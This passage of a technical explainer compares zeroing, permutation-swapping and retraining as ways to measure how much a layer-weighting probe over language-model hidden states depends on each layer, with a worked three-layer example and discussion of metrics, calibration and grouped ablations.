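Training makes the dependence stronger. When training has converged, the slope of the loss with respect to each $w_\ell$ is zero, which means that $(p-y)(s_\ell-Z)$ averages to zero over the training examples. The direct effect of a small change on the loss then cancels out, and the rise in cross-entropy on the training data is approximately

$$\tfrac12\,\alpha_\ell^2\times\text{average of } p(1-p)\,(Z'-s_\ell)^2 .$$

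The weight is now squared and the label $y$ has cancelled, so on the training data this gap reflects how far the layer moves the output on uncertain examples, and it is positive for every layer that differs from the rest. On new data the label does not cancel exactly, so a layer that fits a pattern specific to the training set can have a negative gap. This is one reason to compute gaps only on held-out examples.

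*When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (Javadov, 2026) clearly demonstrates the problem by applying the same zero-and-rescale formula inside two small language models. In these models, each part of a layer receives a weighted average of earlier states instead of the running sum. One was an ordinary transformer converted to this design after training. Its averaging weights came from a fixed formula rather than from learning, with an average of 84% on the current state and the rest split equally among the older ones.

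Javadov sorted the states into four groups and removed one group at a time. Removing the current state lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 8.24, while removing any other group lowered it by at most 0.02. Ranking the four groups by total weight gave the same order as ranking them by this drop. The large drop for the current state is real, because the ordinary transformer had learned to work from that state, but the agreement between the rankings does not support using the weights as a measurement.

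In the second model, which had learned its weights from scratch, the ranking by weight differed from the ranking by gap. In its multi-layer perceptrons, the current state had 60% of the weight and a gap of 1.25, while the starting vectors had 23% and a gap of 6.38. Another group had about 9% and almost no gap. Differences in disagreement can evidently outweigh the built-in correlation. These figures come from a single retrieval task with 200 questions. Javadov adds that the test measures reliance on a pathway, since other pathways may make up for the information it carried.

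The arithmetic of zeroing tends to produce a high correlation between weights and zeroing gaps, so a high correlation is weaker evidence than it appears, and a low one is more informative.

### Swapping a layer's score

Swapping measures how much the finished probe loses when a layer's score no longer has anything to do with the example at hand.

1. Compute the metric for the intact probe on the test set.
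2. Draw a random permutation $\pi$ of the test examples, which assigns to each example $i$ another example $\pi(i)$.
3. Replace the layer's score and leave all the weights alone:

$$Z_i''=Z_i+\alpha_\ell\,(s_{\pi(i),\ell}-s_{i,\ell}).$$

4. Compute the metric again, repeat steps 2 and 3 with new permutations, and subtract the average from the intact value. The difference is the swap gap.

(A random permutation leaves about one example in its own place, which hardly matters in a large test set.)

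Swapping gives the probe only realistic values. The layer really does produce the score $s_{\pi(i),\ell}$ for some example, and its scores keep their mean and spread over the test set. Kyriakou and colleagues chose swapping as their second test because it removes a layer's information about a particular example without feeding the probe corrupt values, which could lower its performance for reasons unrelated to the layer.

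Swapping has a cost of its own, however. Let $m$ be the layer's mean score. The change in the pooled score splits into two parts:

$$Z_i''-Z_i=-\alpha_\ell\,(s_{i,\ell}-m)+\alpha_\ell\,(s_{\pi(i),\ell}-m).$$

The first part removes what the layer contributed about example $i$. The second part adds a random number unrelated to example $i$, with variance $\alpha_\ell^2\,\mathrm{Var}(s_\ell)$. The first part alone has exactly the same effect on AUROC as zeroing, because adding a constant to every score does not change their order. The swap gap in AUROC is therefore the zeroing gap plus any damage from the noise, and subtracting the zeroing gap from the swap gap gives that damage.

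Swapping adds noise that makes a heavily weighted layer look important even when it is redundant. If all layers gave identical scores, every zeroing gap would be zero, but swapping layer $\ell$ would still replace a share $\alpha_\ell$ of the signal with noise, leaving a share $1-\alpha_\ell$. At a weight of 0.5 the noise is as large as the remaining signal, and at a weight of 1/32 it is only 1/31 as large. Swapping is therefore a reasonable test when the weights are spread over many layers, but it exaggerates the importance of a single dominant layer. Its results are also correlated with the weights by construction, because both parts of the change have $\alpha_\ell$ as a factor.

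A group of layers can share one permutation, or each layer can have its own. Both options remove the same signal and differ only in the noise they add. A shared permutation takes all the group's scores from the same other example. Scores from neighbouring layers are usually high or low together, so their noise adds up. Separate permutations draw the scores from different examples, so part of the noise cancels. For three layers with equal weights and nearly identical scores, a shared permutation adds three times as much noise variance as separate ones.

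Kyriakou and colleagues permute each layer separately within their windows of three, which reduces noise. Applying one shared permutation to the whole group instead treats it as a single component and keeps its scores consistent with one another. Either choice is defensible, but gaps from the two methods are not comparable, so researchers have to specify which one they used.

### Permutation importance

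Swapping is an application of permutation importance, which Leo Breiman introduced in 2001 for random forests, a method that combines many decision trees. Permutation importance is measured by shuffling one column of the data and recording how much the model's error rises. In a layer-weighting probe, the layer scores are the columns and the layer weights are their coefficients. Breiman used a single random permutation. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) instead averages over all possible pairs of different examples, so the result doesn't depend on which permutation is drawn. If the layer scores are stored, averaging over a hundred permutations approximates this with little compute.

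Fisher and colleagues also derive an exact formula for any fixed linear predictor, with squared error as the loss. In the notation of the probe, and with $Z$ as the prediction of $y$, swapping layer $\ell$ raises the expected squared error by

$$2\alpha_\ell\Big[\mathrm{Cov}(y,s_\ell)-\sum_{k\neq\ell}\alpha_k\,\mathrm{Cov}(s_k,s_\ell)\Big].$$

The bracket is the part of the layer's covariance with the label that the other layers do not already account for, and it need not be small for a redundant layer. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) shows that when the coefficients are fitted by least squares, a swap raises the squared error by an average of $2\alpha_\ell^2\,\mathrm{Var}(s_\ell)$, however strongly the feature correlates with the others. Half of this rise comes from the lost signal and half from the added noise. A layer-weighting probe minimises cross-entropy with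 positive weights, so the result is only a rough guide, but it shows why a swap gap is a poor measure of redundancy.

Statisticians also object to permutation importance because shuffling one column can produce combinations that never occur. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of retired children. The model wasn't trained on such cases, so its predictions for them are extrapolations. Swapping a layer's score has the same defect. Layer 14's score may come from one example and the scores of layers 13 and 15 from another, although in any real example the hidden states at layers 13 and 15 each differ from layer 14's by a single term.

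How serious this objection is depends on the classifier. Hooker and Mentch simulated data with ten features, two of which had a correlation of 0.9. Random forests and small neural networks ranked these two above other features with the same true effect, but linear models kept the correct order. A layer-weighting probe applies a linear formula before its final sigmoid, so it treats unfamiliar combinations the same way as familiar ones. The objection would be stronger against a probe with a large classifier, such as the larger one that Zaiem and colleagues used.

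A modified swap avoids most of the noise. Fisher and colleagues define a conditional version of their measure that swaps values only between examples that match on all other features. It measures how much a model gets from one feature that it could not have learned from the others. Exact matches are rare, so they also describe predicting the feature from the others and permuting only the prediction errors. For layer $\ell$, this means regressing its score on the other layers' scores and swapping the residuals, which reduces the added variance to $\alpha_\ell^2$ times the variance of those residuals.

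Borgonovo and colleagues found that even shuffling residuals can create points outside the range of the data. They prevent this by transforming each feature to have a bell-shaped distribution before shuffling, then converting it back afterwards. This matters mainly for non-linear models, and shuffling without it should be enough for a linear probe.

### Retraining without the layer

Retraining measures what the layer supplies that no combination of other layers can replace.

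1. Train the probe on all $L$ layers and compute the metric on the test set.
2. Delete layer $\ell$ from the list, so that the softmax runs over the remaining $L-1$ layers.
3. Train $w$, $v$ and $b$ afresh on the same training examples with the same settings, which gives

$$p_{-\ell}=\sigma\Big(v'\cdot\sum_{k\neq\ell}\alpha'_k h_k+b'\Big).$$

4. Compute the metric for the new probe on the same test examples and subtract it from the first value. The difference is the retraining gap.

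In statistics, this is the leave-one-covariate-out method, or LOCO, where a covariate is any input variable. *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016) proposed it under that name. With $\hat\mu$ for the fitted model and $\hat\mu_{(-j)}$ for the model refitted without covariate $j$, the method compares their errors on a new example:

$$\Delta_j=|y-\hat\mu_{(-j)}(x)|-|y-\hat\mu(x)| .$$

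Each test example has its own $\Delta_j$, so one can look at the whole distribution and test whether its median is above zero. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) notes that, with squared error, the average $\Delta_j$ over examples is, up to a scale factor, a version of $R^2$ (the share of variance explained) that does not assume a linear model.

The retraining gap compares two probes, so it does not show how either one works. A finished probe may fail without a layer that a retrained probe does not need. Fisher and colleagues make the same point about refitting in general, and call the result "algorithm reliance" because the two models share only their training procedure.

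This is the normal case in a residual stream. Deleting layer $\ell$ forces $\alpha_\ell$ to zero, so the shares defined earlier satisfy $C_\ell=C_{\ell+1}$. The retrained probe can no longer give the outputs of layers $\ell$ and $\ell+1$ different shares, but it loses nothing else. This is only approximately true if the hidden states are normalised. The last layer is an exception, because no other hidden state contains its output. For any other single layer, the retraining gap should be close to zero, so a small gap is hardly evidence that the layer is unimportant.

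Hooker and Mentch quantify how retraining differs from swapping in linear regression. Dropping a feature and refitting raises the average squared error by about the squared coefficient times the part of the feature's variance that the other features cannot predict. If the other layers' scores predicted 99% of the variance in layer $\ell$'s score, this formula would give a retraining gap 1/200 as large as the swap gap. The real gap could be even smaller, because retraining the probe can also change $v$.

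The same kind of disagreement also appeared in real data, with a random forest that predicted hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features. Temperature was among the important features when its values were shuffled without retraining the model, but among the unimportant ones when a new model was trained on the shuffled data, probably because other features carried much of the same information.

Shuffling a feature and then retraining has the advantage of keeping the number of inputs the same in both models. For statistical comparisons, Hooker and Mentch prefer it to dropping the feature. The difference is negligible for a layer-weighting probe, since dropping a layer removes one of several thousand parameters.

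Retraining also takes the most compute of the three tests. A model with 32 layers requires 33 probes for each random seed, or 165 for five seeds, while zeroing and swapping require only five. Each probe trains quickly because the hidden states are already on disk, but tuning the learning rate for each one multiplies the number of runs. The comparison is also noisier, because two separately trained probes differ by chance, and that variation can easily hide a true AUROC gap of 0.002.

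The retraining gap shows whether a layer is necessary, while the single-layer score, which also requires a new probe for each layer, shows whether it is sufficient. Twenty similar layers in the middle of a model can all have high single-layer scores and retraining gaps of zero. A layer that predicts the label poorly by itself may still be necessary if its contribution to the probe cancels an error that the other layers share.

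*Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models* (2024) criticises leave-one-covariate-out because it measures only what each variable adds to all the others and misses the high value of a group as a whole. The obvious response is to leave out several layers together. *Bootstrapping and Sample Splitting For High-Dimensional, Assumption-Free Inference* (2016) notes that extending the method to several variables poses no conceptual difficulty. For correlated features, the most reliable check Hooker and Mentch know of is to remove pairs together and retrain. In a transformer, removing a pair of layers is usually not enough, because the layers on either side can still compensate for the loss.

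### The equal-weight control

If a probe's weights and zeroing gaps both peak at layers 14 to 18, the gaps may be large there because the scores of these layers differ from the rest in a useful way, or only because the weights are large. A second probe with equal weights can distinguish between these two causes.

1. Fix every layer weight at $1/L$ and train only $v$ and $b$, on the same data.
2. Zero or swap the layers of this probe in the same way as for the original one.
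3. Plot both sets of gaps against depth and compute Spearman's rho between them.

With equal weights, zeroing layer $\ell$ changes the pooled score by

$$Z'-Z=\frac{1}{L-1}\,(Z-s_\ell).$$

The weight is now the same for every layer, so any difference between the gaps must come from the scores. If the gaps still peak at layers 14 to 18, the learned weights did not produce the peak. If the peak flattens or moves, the original gaps mostly reflected how one probe happened to distribute its weight.

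The training recipe above compares only the overall performance of the two probes, which does not show whether they depend on the same layers. Kyriakou and colleagues compared both overall performance and layer dependence. Across two models, two question sets and two token positions, the gaps of the learned and equal-weight probes were correlated with a rho of at least 0.92 on measures of discrimination, for both zeroing and swapping. They conclude that the pattern over depth is a property of the hidden states, not an artefact of the learned weights.

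The control firmly supports the second half of that conclusion. The first half needs some qualification, because the two probes share much more than the hidden states. Both use a linear read-out and learn from the same labels, so the pattern describes the hidden states as read by this kind of probe. Both sets of gaps also come from overlapping windows of three layers, which smooths the curves and tends to raise the correlation between them. In the swap test, layers with more variable scores receive more noise even when all the weights are equal.

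Comparing the learned weights with the gaps of the equal-weight probe avoids the built-in correlation, because those gaps do not contain the learned weights as a factor. If this rho is positive, multiplication by the weight cannot explain it. If it is close to zero but the rho between the learned weights and the learned probe's own gaps is high, most of the apparent agreement between weights and gaps came from that multiplication.

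## A worked example with three layers

For a probe with three layers, one can compute all of these gaps by hand. In the example below, the layer weights agree perfectly with the zeroing gaps and the swap gaps, but the probe does not need the layer that ranks first on all three measures.

### The probe

The label $y$ is +1 or −1, equally often. (These values make the arithmetic simpler than 1 and 0.) The layer scores are

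$$s_A=s_B=y+e_1,\qquad s_C=\tfrac12 y+e_2,$$

where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are independent, normally distributed noise with mean 0 and variance 1. Layers A and B give the same score on every example. This happens in a residual stream when the read-out is insensitive to whatever layer B adds. Layer C has a weaker signal, but its noise is independent of the noise in A and B. That is a simplification, because the layers of a real model share a running sum and so share some of their noise.

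The layer weights are 1/2 for A, 1/6 for B and 1/3 for C, which gives the pooled score

$$Z=\tfrac12 s_A+\tfrac16 s_B+\tfrac13 s_C=\tfrac56\,y+\tfrac23\,e_1+\tfrac13\,e_2 .$$

### From the pooled score to the AUROC

Suppose the scores are normally distributed with mean $m$ for positives and $-m$ for negatives, and standard deviation $d$ within each class. The difference between a positive and a negative score then has mean $2m$ and standard deviation $\sqrt2\,d$. The AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive:

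$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{2m}{\sqrt2\,d}\right)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt2\,m}{d}\right).$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. *ROC curve analysis for functional markers* (2024) gives a more general version of the formula that holds for any linear weights, not only the best ones, so it still applies after we zero a layer.

For the full probe, $m=5/6$ and $d^2=4/9+1/9=5/9$, so $d=0.745$. Then $\sqrt2\times0.833/0.745=1.581$, and $\Phi(1.581)=0.943$.

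No other weights would give a higher AUROC. *Evaluating the role of correlation among markers in prediction models* (Sabroso-Lasa, Esteban and colleagues, 2026) gives the best weights for normally distributed markers as the inverse of the sum of the two classes' covariance matrices, multiplied by the difference between the class means. Because A and B are identical, the three-layer matrix has no inverse, so the calculation has to treat the pair as a single marker. The class means then differ by 2 for the pair and by 1 for C, and the noise is equal and independent. The best ratio is therefore 2 to 1, as in this probe. The calculation fixes the total weight of A and B but not how that weight is divided between them.

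Cross-entropy training has the same optimum, since the log-odds of a positive label are $2s_A+s_C=3Z$ and the read-out $v$ can absorb the factor of 3. If the probe started with equal weights, the weights on A and B would get identical updates and stay equal. The uneven split in the example could come from random starting values.

### Removing layer A in three ways

Zeroing layer A leaves weights of 1/6 for B and 1/3 for C, which the softmax rescales to 1/3 and 2/3. The new pooled score is

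$$Z'=\tfrac13(y+e_1)+\tfrac23\left(\tfrac12y+e_2\right)=\tfrac23\,y+\tfrac13\,e_1+\tfrac23\,e_2 .$$

Now $m=2/3$ and $d$ is still 0.745. The AUROC is $\Phi(\sqrt2\times0.667/0.745)=\Phi(1.265)=0.897$, so the zeroing gap is 0.943 − 0.897 = 0.046. The probe has lost no information, because layer B still supplies everything that A did. The whole gap arises because the shared signal now has half the weight of C, when it should have twice C's weight.

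Swapping replaces A's score with $y'+e_1'$ from another example:

$$Z''=\tfrac13\,y+\tfrac12\,y'+\tfrac16\,e_1+\tfrac13\,e_2+\tfrac12\,e_1' .$$

The swapped label $y'$ is +1 or −1 whatever the true label is, so one has to average over it. In a random pair of one positive and one negative example, the two swapped labels change the difference in score by +1, 0 or −1, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The mean difference is therefore 5/3, 2/3 or −1/3. The noise in the difference has variance $2\times(1/36+4/36+9/36)=7/9$, so its standard deviation is 0.882. Dividing the means by this value gives

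$$\tfrac14\Phi(1.890)+\tfrac12\Phi(0.756)+\tfrac14\Phi(-0.378)=0.718,$$

and a swap gap of 0.225, nearly five times the zeroing gap.

Assume that the read-out $v$ is already optimal, so retraining changes only the weights. Without A, retraining gives B a weight of 2/3 and C a weight of 1/3. Every pooled score stays the same, so the retraining gap is 0.

### All the measures side by side

The same steps give the rest of the table. The last column treats A and B as a group, and the group's swap gap comes from applying the same permutation to both.

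| Measure | A | B | C | A and B together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer weight | 0.500 | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| AUROC when used alone | 0.921 | 0.921 | 0.760 | 0.921 |
| Zeroing gap | 0.046 | 0.001 | 0.022 | 0.183 |
| Swap gap | 0.225 | 0.015 | 0.052 | 0.352 |
| Retraining gap | 0 | 0 | 0.022 | 0.183 |

The weights, the zeroing gaps and the swap gaps all rank the layers A, C, B, so Spearman's rho between any two of them is 1. These values have no sampling error, so more data would not change them. Yet C is the only layer that the probe cannot replace. When tied layers get their average rank, the weights have a rho of 0 with both the retraining gaps and the single-layer scores.

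*Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures* (Bladen, Cutler and Wisler, 2025) distinguishes a variable's importance to a particular model from its importance to the prediction task. Layer A is important to this probe but not to the task.

Researchers disagree about which measure is better for such a variable. Gao, Stevens and colleagues (2022), in *Lazy Estimation of Variable Importance for Large Neural Networks*, define importance as the predictive power lost when a variable is no longer available. By that definition the retraining gap is correct, and disabling a variable in the finished model can greatly overestimate its importance. *Shannon observables* (2025) supports this view with information theory. It finds that the unavoidable loss from removing a source is the share of the information that depends critically on it. That share is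 zero for layer A, so better weights could have avoided its entire zeroing gap. *Disentangled Feature Importance*, however, reports simulations in which most leave-one-out measures underestimated the importance of correlated features.

In the example, both positions are reasonable: the probe can do without A, but A alone still reaches 0.921.

### Moving weight between A and B

A and B give identical scores, so every prediction stays the same however their combined weight of 2/3 is divided between them. All the probes in this table have an AUROC of 0.943, but the gaps change a great deal.

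| Weights of A, B, C | Zeroing gaps of A, B, C | Swap gaps of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| 2/3, 0, 1/3 | 0.183, 0, 0.022 | 0.352, 0, 0.052 |
| 1/2, 1/6, 1/3 | 0.046, 0.001, 0.022 | 0.225, 0.015, 0.052 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.010, 0.010, 0.022 | 0.089, 0.089, 0.052 |
| 1/6, 1/2, 1/3 | 0.001, 0.046, 0.022 | 0.015, 0.225, 0.052 |

Swapping the weights of A and B reverses which layer looks important. Someone who trained only the second probe would conclude that A matters and B hardly does, and zeroing would seem to confirm this. The fourth probe makes the same predictions but would lead to the opposite conclusion.

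Dong and Rudin (*Variable Importance Clouds*, 2019) recommend examining a variable's importance across all models that predict almost equally well, instead of in one model. When two features are highly correlated, one may be important only in models where the other is not. Here, layer A's zeroing gap can lie anywhere from 0 to 0.183 among probes with identical predictions. Layer C's gaps are the same in every row because no other layer can replace it.

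With equal weights, the two ablation methods also give conflicting rankings. Zeroing ranks C first, because removing either copy moves the proportions only slightly away from the best ones. Swapping ranks C last. Of A's swap gap of 0.089, only 0.010 comes from the lost signal and 0.079 from the noise that swapping adds.

Kyriakou and colleagues point out that the good performance of their equal-weight probe shows that a probe can recover the signal in more than one way, but does not show that the signal is spread evenly over the layers. The third row also illustrates this, since the three layers have equal weights although C is clearly less informative.

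Each copy of a layer looks less important as more copies are added. Suppose three identical layers share the weight of 2/3 equally. Each then has a zeroing gap of 0.003 and a swap gap of 0.031, so both methods rank C above all three copies. *Correlation and variable importance in random forests* (2013) derives a similar result for permutation importance, which falls towards zero as the number of correlated variables grows. An independent variable can then rank above them even if it is less informative. In the same way, each of ten similar layers in the middle of a transformer could rank below a single unusual layer.

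### Removing both copies

Only removing A and B together shows how much the probe depends on the signal in them. Zeroing both leaves only C, and the AUROC falls from 0.943 to 0.760. This gap of 0.183 is almost four times 0.047, the sum of the gaps from zeroing each layer separately. The group's retraining gap is also 0.183, because no other layer can make up for the loss.

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, discusses the general problem, which philosophers call overdetermination. If two children throw rocks at a bottle at the same time, and either rock alone would have broken it, removing one rock at a time suggests that neither broke it. Mueller concludes that researchers may have to test sets of components as well as individual ones. He adds that redundant components in a neural network often have effects that add up, in which case removing any one of them would still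 make a measurable difference. The scores in the three-layer example do add up, but because AUROC depends on the ratio of signal to noise, B's separate gap is only 0.001, which a real experiment could easily miss.

Something similar happens inside language models. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three attention heads (parts of an attention module) help the model choose "Mary". The model originally preferred the right name by a margin of 2.57. Disabling all three heads changed that margin by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensated. Disabling the three heads and their backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

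The backup heads become more active when the main heads fail, whereas in the probe, zeroing layer A doesn't change layer B's score. In both cases, adding up the effects of single removals underestimates the group's effect.

### If the copies are not exact

Real layers are similar but not identical. To see how much this matters, let A and B have the same signal as before but separate noise terms with correlation $r$. With the best weights, the AUROC of the full probe becomes

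$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{4}{1+r}+\frac12}\,\right).$$

The first term under the root comes from Sabroso-Lasa and colleagues' formula for two equally good markers, and the second is C's contribution. Without A, the best AUROC is still 0.943. The retraining gap for A is therefore 0.040 if the noise is independent, 0.019 if $r=0.5$, and 0.002 if $r=0.95$.

When $r=0.95$, the split between A and B does affect the predictions, and an equal split is best. But keeping the original weights of 1/2, 1/6 and 1/3 lowers the AUROC by only 0.0005. Training therefore favors the equal split only very weakly, and two random seeds could easily produce different splits with no visible difference in performance.

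### Dividing layer C's activations by ten

The last variation changes only the units. Go back to the exact copies and divide every number in layer C's hidden state by ten, so that its score is also a tenth as large. To keep the predictions the same, the weights before normalisation have to be

$$\tfrac12,\qquad \tfrac16,\qquad 10\times\tfrac13=\tfrac{10}{3}.$$

They sum to 4, and dividing by 4 gives the new layer weights:

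| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original layer weight | 0.500 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| Layer weight after dividing C by ten | 0.125 | 0.042 | 0.833 |
| Zeroing gap in both cases | 0.046 | 0.001 | 0.022 |
| Swap gap in both cases | 0.225 | 0.015 | 0.052 |

The pooled score is now a quarter of its old size, and multiplying $v$ by 4 restores it. Each layer then contributes what it did before, so none of the gaps change. But layer C's weight has risen from a third to five sixths, and rho between the weights and either set of gaps has fallen from 1 to 0.5. In the real speech models that Yang and colleagues tested, the last layers also have small activations and very large weights.

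Dong and Rudin prove the corresponding result for unpenalized linear regression: rescaling a feature changes its coefficient but not how much a good model relies on it. The correction suggested earlier for weight plots, multiplying each weight by the standard deviation of its layer's score, gives 0.71 for A, 0.24 for B and 0.37 for C both before and after the change of units (with $v$ rescaled as above). This removes the effect of scale but still ranks A far above its exact copy.

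## Measuring the gap: metric, data, seeds and groups of layers

The three-layer example used one metric and had no sampling error. In a real experiment, the gap also depends on the metric, the test examples, the random seed and the number of layers removed at once. Each of these choices can change which layers look important.

### Discrimination and calibration

The sigmoid turns the probe's output logit, $Z+b$, into a probability. Doubling every logit, or adding a constant to all of them, changes ECE and the Brier score but not AUROC. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the label (1 or 0).

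Suppose two layers each have a weight of 1/2, and the second layer's score is zero on every example, so it holds no information. Half the logits are 2 and half are −2. The probe is perfectly calibrated, so 88% of the examples with a logit of 2 are positive, as are 12% of those with a logit of −2. Zeroing the second layer gives the first all the weight, which doubles every logit. The predicted probabilities become 98% and 2%, but the outcomes don't change. The AUROC gap is zero, while the ECE rises from 0 to 0.10 and the Brier score from 0.105 to 0.115, so the ECE and Brier score both make the second layer look useful when it isn't.

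Zeroing can also shift the logits. The formula for the zeroed score gives an average shift of $\frac{\alpha_\ell}{1-\alpha_\ell}$ times the mean pooled score minus the layer's mean score. If a layer has a weight of 0.2 and a mean score 4 below the pooled mean, zeroing it raises the average logit by 1, enough to turn a probability of 0.50 into 0.73. $b$ doesn't correct for this shift because training set it to suit the old mean. Swapping keeps the mean, so it causes no shift, but the noise it adds usually leaves the probe overconfident.

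The remedy is to refit a temperature $T$ and a bias $c$ before measuring:

$$p=\sigma\!\left(\frac{Z'+b}{T}+c\right).$$

One fits both numbers by cross-entropy on labelled examples outside the training and test sets, and does the same for the intact probe. This rescaling does not affect AUROC as long as $T$ is positive. In the two-layer example, $T=2$ repairs the damage completely. In the three-layer example, zeroing layer A makes the logits 1.25 times too large. Setting $T=1.25$ corrects their scale, but the AUROC gap of 0.046 remains because layer C still has too much weight relative to B.

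*Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) gives the theory behind this step. It applies to proper losses, such as cross-entropy and the Brier score, which are lowest on average when the stated probabilities are the true ones. Such a loss is the sum of a calibration error, which the best possible adjustment of the outputs would remove, and a refinement error, which would remain. The loss after refitting estimates the refinement error, and the reduction due to refitting estimates the calibration error. Each layer therefore has two gaps, one for lost discrimination and one for badly scaled outputs. Berta and colleagues refit only a temperature $T$, but a yes-or-no probe needs its bias refitted too, since dividing by $T$ cannot correct logits that are all too high.

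ECE is poorly suited to small gaps. It is not a proper loss, and Berta and colleagues note that estimates based on bins are biased. With ten bins of 100 test examples each, a perfectly calibrated probe with all its probabilities near 0.5 would have an ECE of about 0.04 by chance. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) favors bins with equal numbers of examples, which avoids nearly empty bins but doesn't remove the bias. For gaps of a few thousandths, comparing the Brier score before and after refitting is better.

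*Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) tested how well refitting a temperature can correct calibration after layers are deleted from the model itself, an encoder that assigns probabilities to items in a single pass. Deleting six layers left the ranking of items nearly intact, but the expected calibration error (ECE) on synthetic test sets was 39.2%. Refitting the temperature reduced it to 2.8%. The fitted temperature was 0.24, so the shortened model's logits were about four times too small. With twelve layers deleted, the ECE was still 28.4% after refitting, because the model's decisions had changed as well. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) similarly found that removing attention layers from Mistral and Llama models could make calibration error fluctuate much more than accuracy.

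### Likelihood, generation and the choice of task

The metric can also change the results of model ablation. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed layers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B and scored the models in three ways on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Two of the methods used likelihood. One compared the probabilities of the answer options, and the other used the probability of the answer as a continuation of the text. In the third, the model wrote until it reached an answer.

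With both likelihood metrics, accuracy fell mainly when one of the earliest layers was removed. When the model had to write its answer, removing middle and deep layers also caused substantial drops. The models and questions stayed the same, so this is good evidence that the metric alone can change which layers look important.

Song and colleagues ran the same kind of ablation on other tasks. The drops are in accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1.

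| Task | Model | Scoring | Largest drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | Llama 3.1 8B | Likelihood | Up to 0.3, in early layers |
| MathQA (multiple-choice mathematics) | Llama 3.1 8B | Likelihood | Up to 0.06 in early layers, with smaller losses into the middle |
| Key-value retrieval (looking up a stored pair) | Llama 3.1 8B | Likelihood | Up to 0.8, in the first few layers |
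| GSM8K (mathematics word problems) | Qwen3-8B | Generation | Over 0.5 at worst, with large drops at layers 6, 23 and 35 |
| GSM8K | Llama 3.1 8B | Generation | 0.6 or more, in shallow and middle layers |

These results are harder to interpret than the MMLU comparison because the task and the scoring change together. Song and colleagues conclude that reasoning relies heavily on deeper layers. Their Qwen results support that conclusion better than their Llama results, where the deeper layers mattered less.

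A follow-up by Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, separated the effect of the task from the effect of answer length. They removed single layers from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Some removals sharply reduced performance in mathematics and coding, while summarisation was mostly stable. They then gave the models 200 short sums such as (7 + 5) − 6 and scored only the first token of the answer. In Llama, removing layers near the middle greatly reduced both the probability of the correct token and the accuracy, even though the model didn't have to write out any reasoning. A likelihood metric can therefore show that middle layers matter if the task depends on what they compute.

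Shrestha and colleagues also found a layer whose importance depended on which property of the text they measured. Without layer 24, Mistral kept producing rambling text after it had given a valid answer. Their measures of repetition rose sharply, with no matching drop in task performance. *Rethinking Layer Redundancy* (2026) makes the general point that the best set of layers to remove depends on the data and the objective as well as the model.

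Even two metrics for the same output can disagree, because probability is not linear in the logit. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) notes that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 or by 40 percentage points, depending on its starting value. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) tested whether different metrics detect an attention head in GPT-2 small that Wang and colleagues had discovered, which works against the correct name in sentences like the "Mary and John" example. They altered the prompts, which reduced the probability of the original name to 0.03, and then restored the head's original output. The probability could fall by at most another 0.03, too little to distinguish the head from the others, but the difference between the logits of the two names revealed it. AUROC has the same limitation near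 0.5 and near 1, where it can hardly change in one direction.

### Test data

Measuring the gap requires three separate sets of examples. The first is for training the probe. The second is for refitting the temperature and bias and for making any choices, such as which block of layers to examine. The third is for the measurement itself.

If the probe will be used on other kinds of data, one should measure the gap there too, because a layer can help on one distribution and hurt on another. Suppose two layers have a weight of 1/2 each and, in the notation of the three-layer example, scores of $s_1=y+e_1$ and $s_2=y+e_2$. The full probe has an AUROC of 0.977, and zeroing the second layer lowers it to 0.921, so the gap is 0.056. Now suppose the second layer relied on a cue that is missing from the new data, so its score there is only the noise $e_2$. The same probe, with the same weights, now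 has an AUROC of 0.841, and zeroing the second layer raises it to 0.921, so the gap is −0.080. A real case is the voice-conversion task in SUPERB, where a cue that was harmless in training did harm in testing. Kyriakou and colleagues measure the gap on both the training language and languages the probe has never seen.

Changing the share of positive examples affects calibration but not necessarily AUROC. If the share falls from 40% to 20% and nothing else changes, every logit of a calibrated probe is too high by 0.98. Any ablation that happens to lower the logits will then appear to help.

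Something similar happened when *Sirius-Tiamat* moved from synthetic data to public benchmarks. The intact model was overconfident there, with 57% average confidence, 37% accuracy and an ECE of 20.0%. Deleting layers flattened the probabilities, which offset the overconfidence and reduced the ECE to 7.5%. Judged on these benchmarks alone, the deleted layers would seem to have been harming calibration. Refitting both the intact and the changed probe on labelled examples from the new distribution avoids this mistake. Without such labels, AUROC gaps are easier to interpret than ECE gaps.

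### Groups of layers

Removing one layer usually produces a small gap because neighbouring layers hold similar information. The common solution is to remove a sliding window of layers. With a window of three, one removes layers 1 to 3, then layers 2 to 4, and so on, and assigns each gap to the middle layer of its window. A model with 32 layers has 30 such windows.

Ablating windows of three adjacent layers makes the gaps easier to detect but blurs the profile. Ablating any of the three windows that contain a single essential layer lowers performance, so the layer appears as a plateau three layers wide. Two essential layers with one layer between them produce a single broad plateau.

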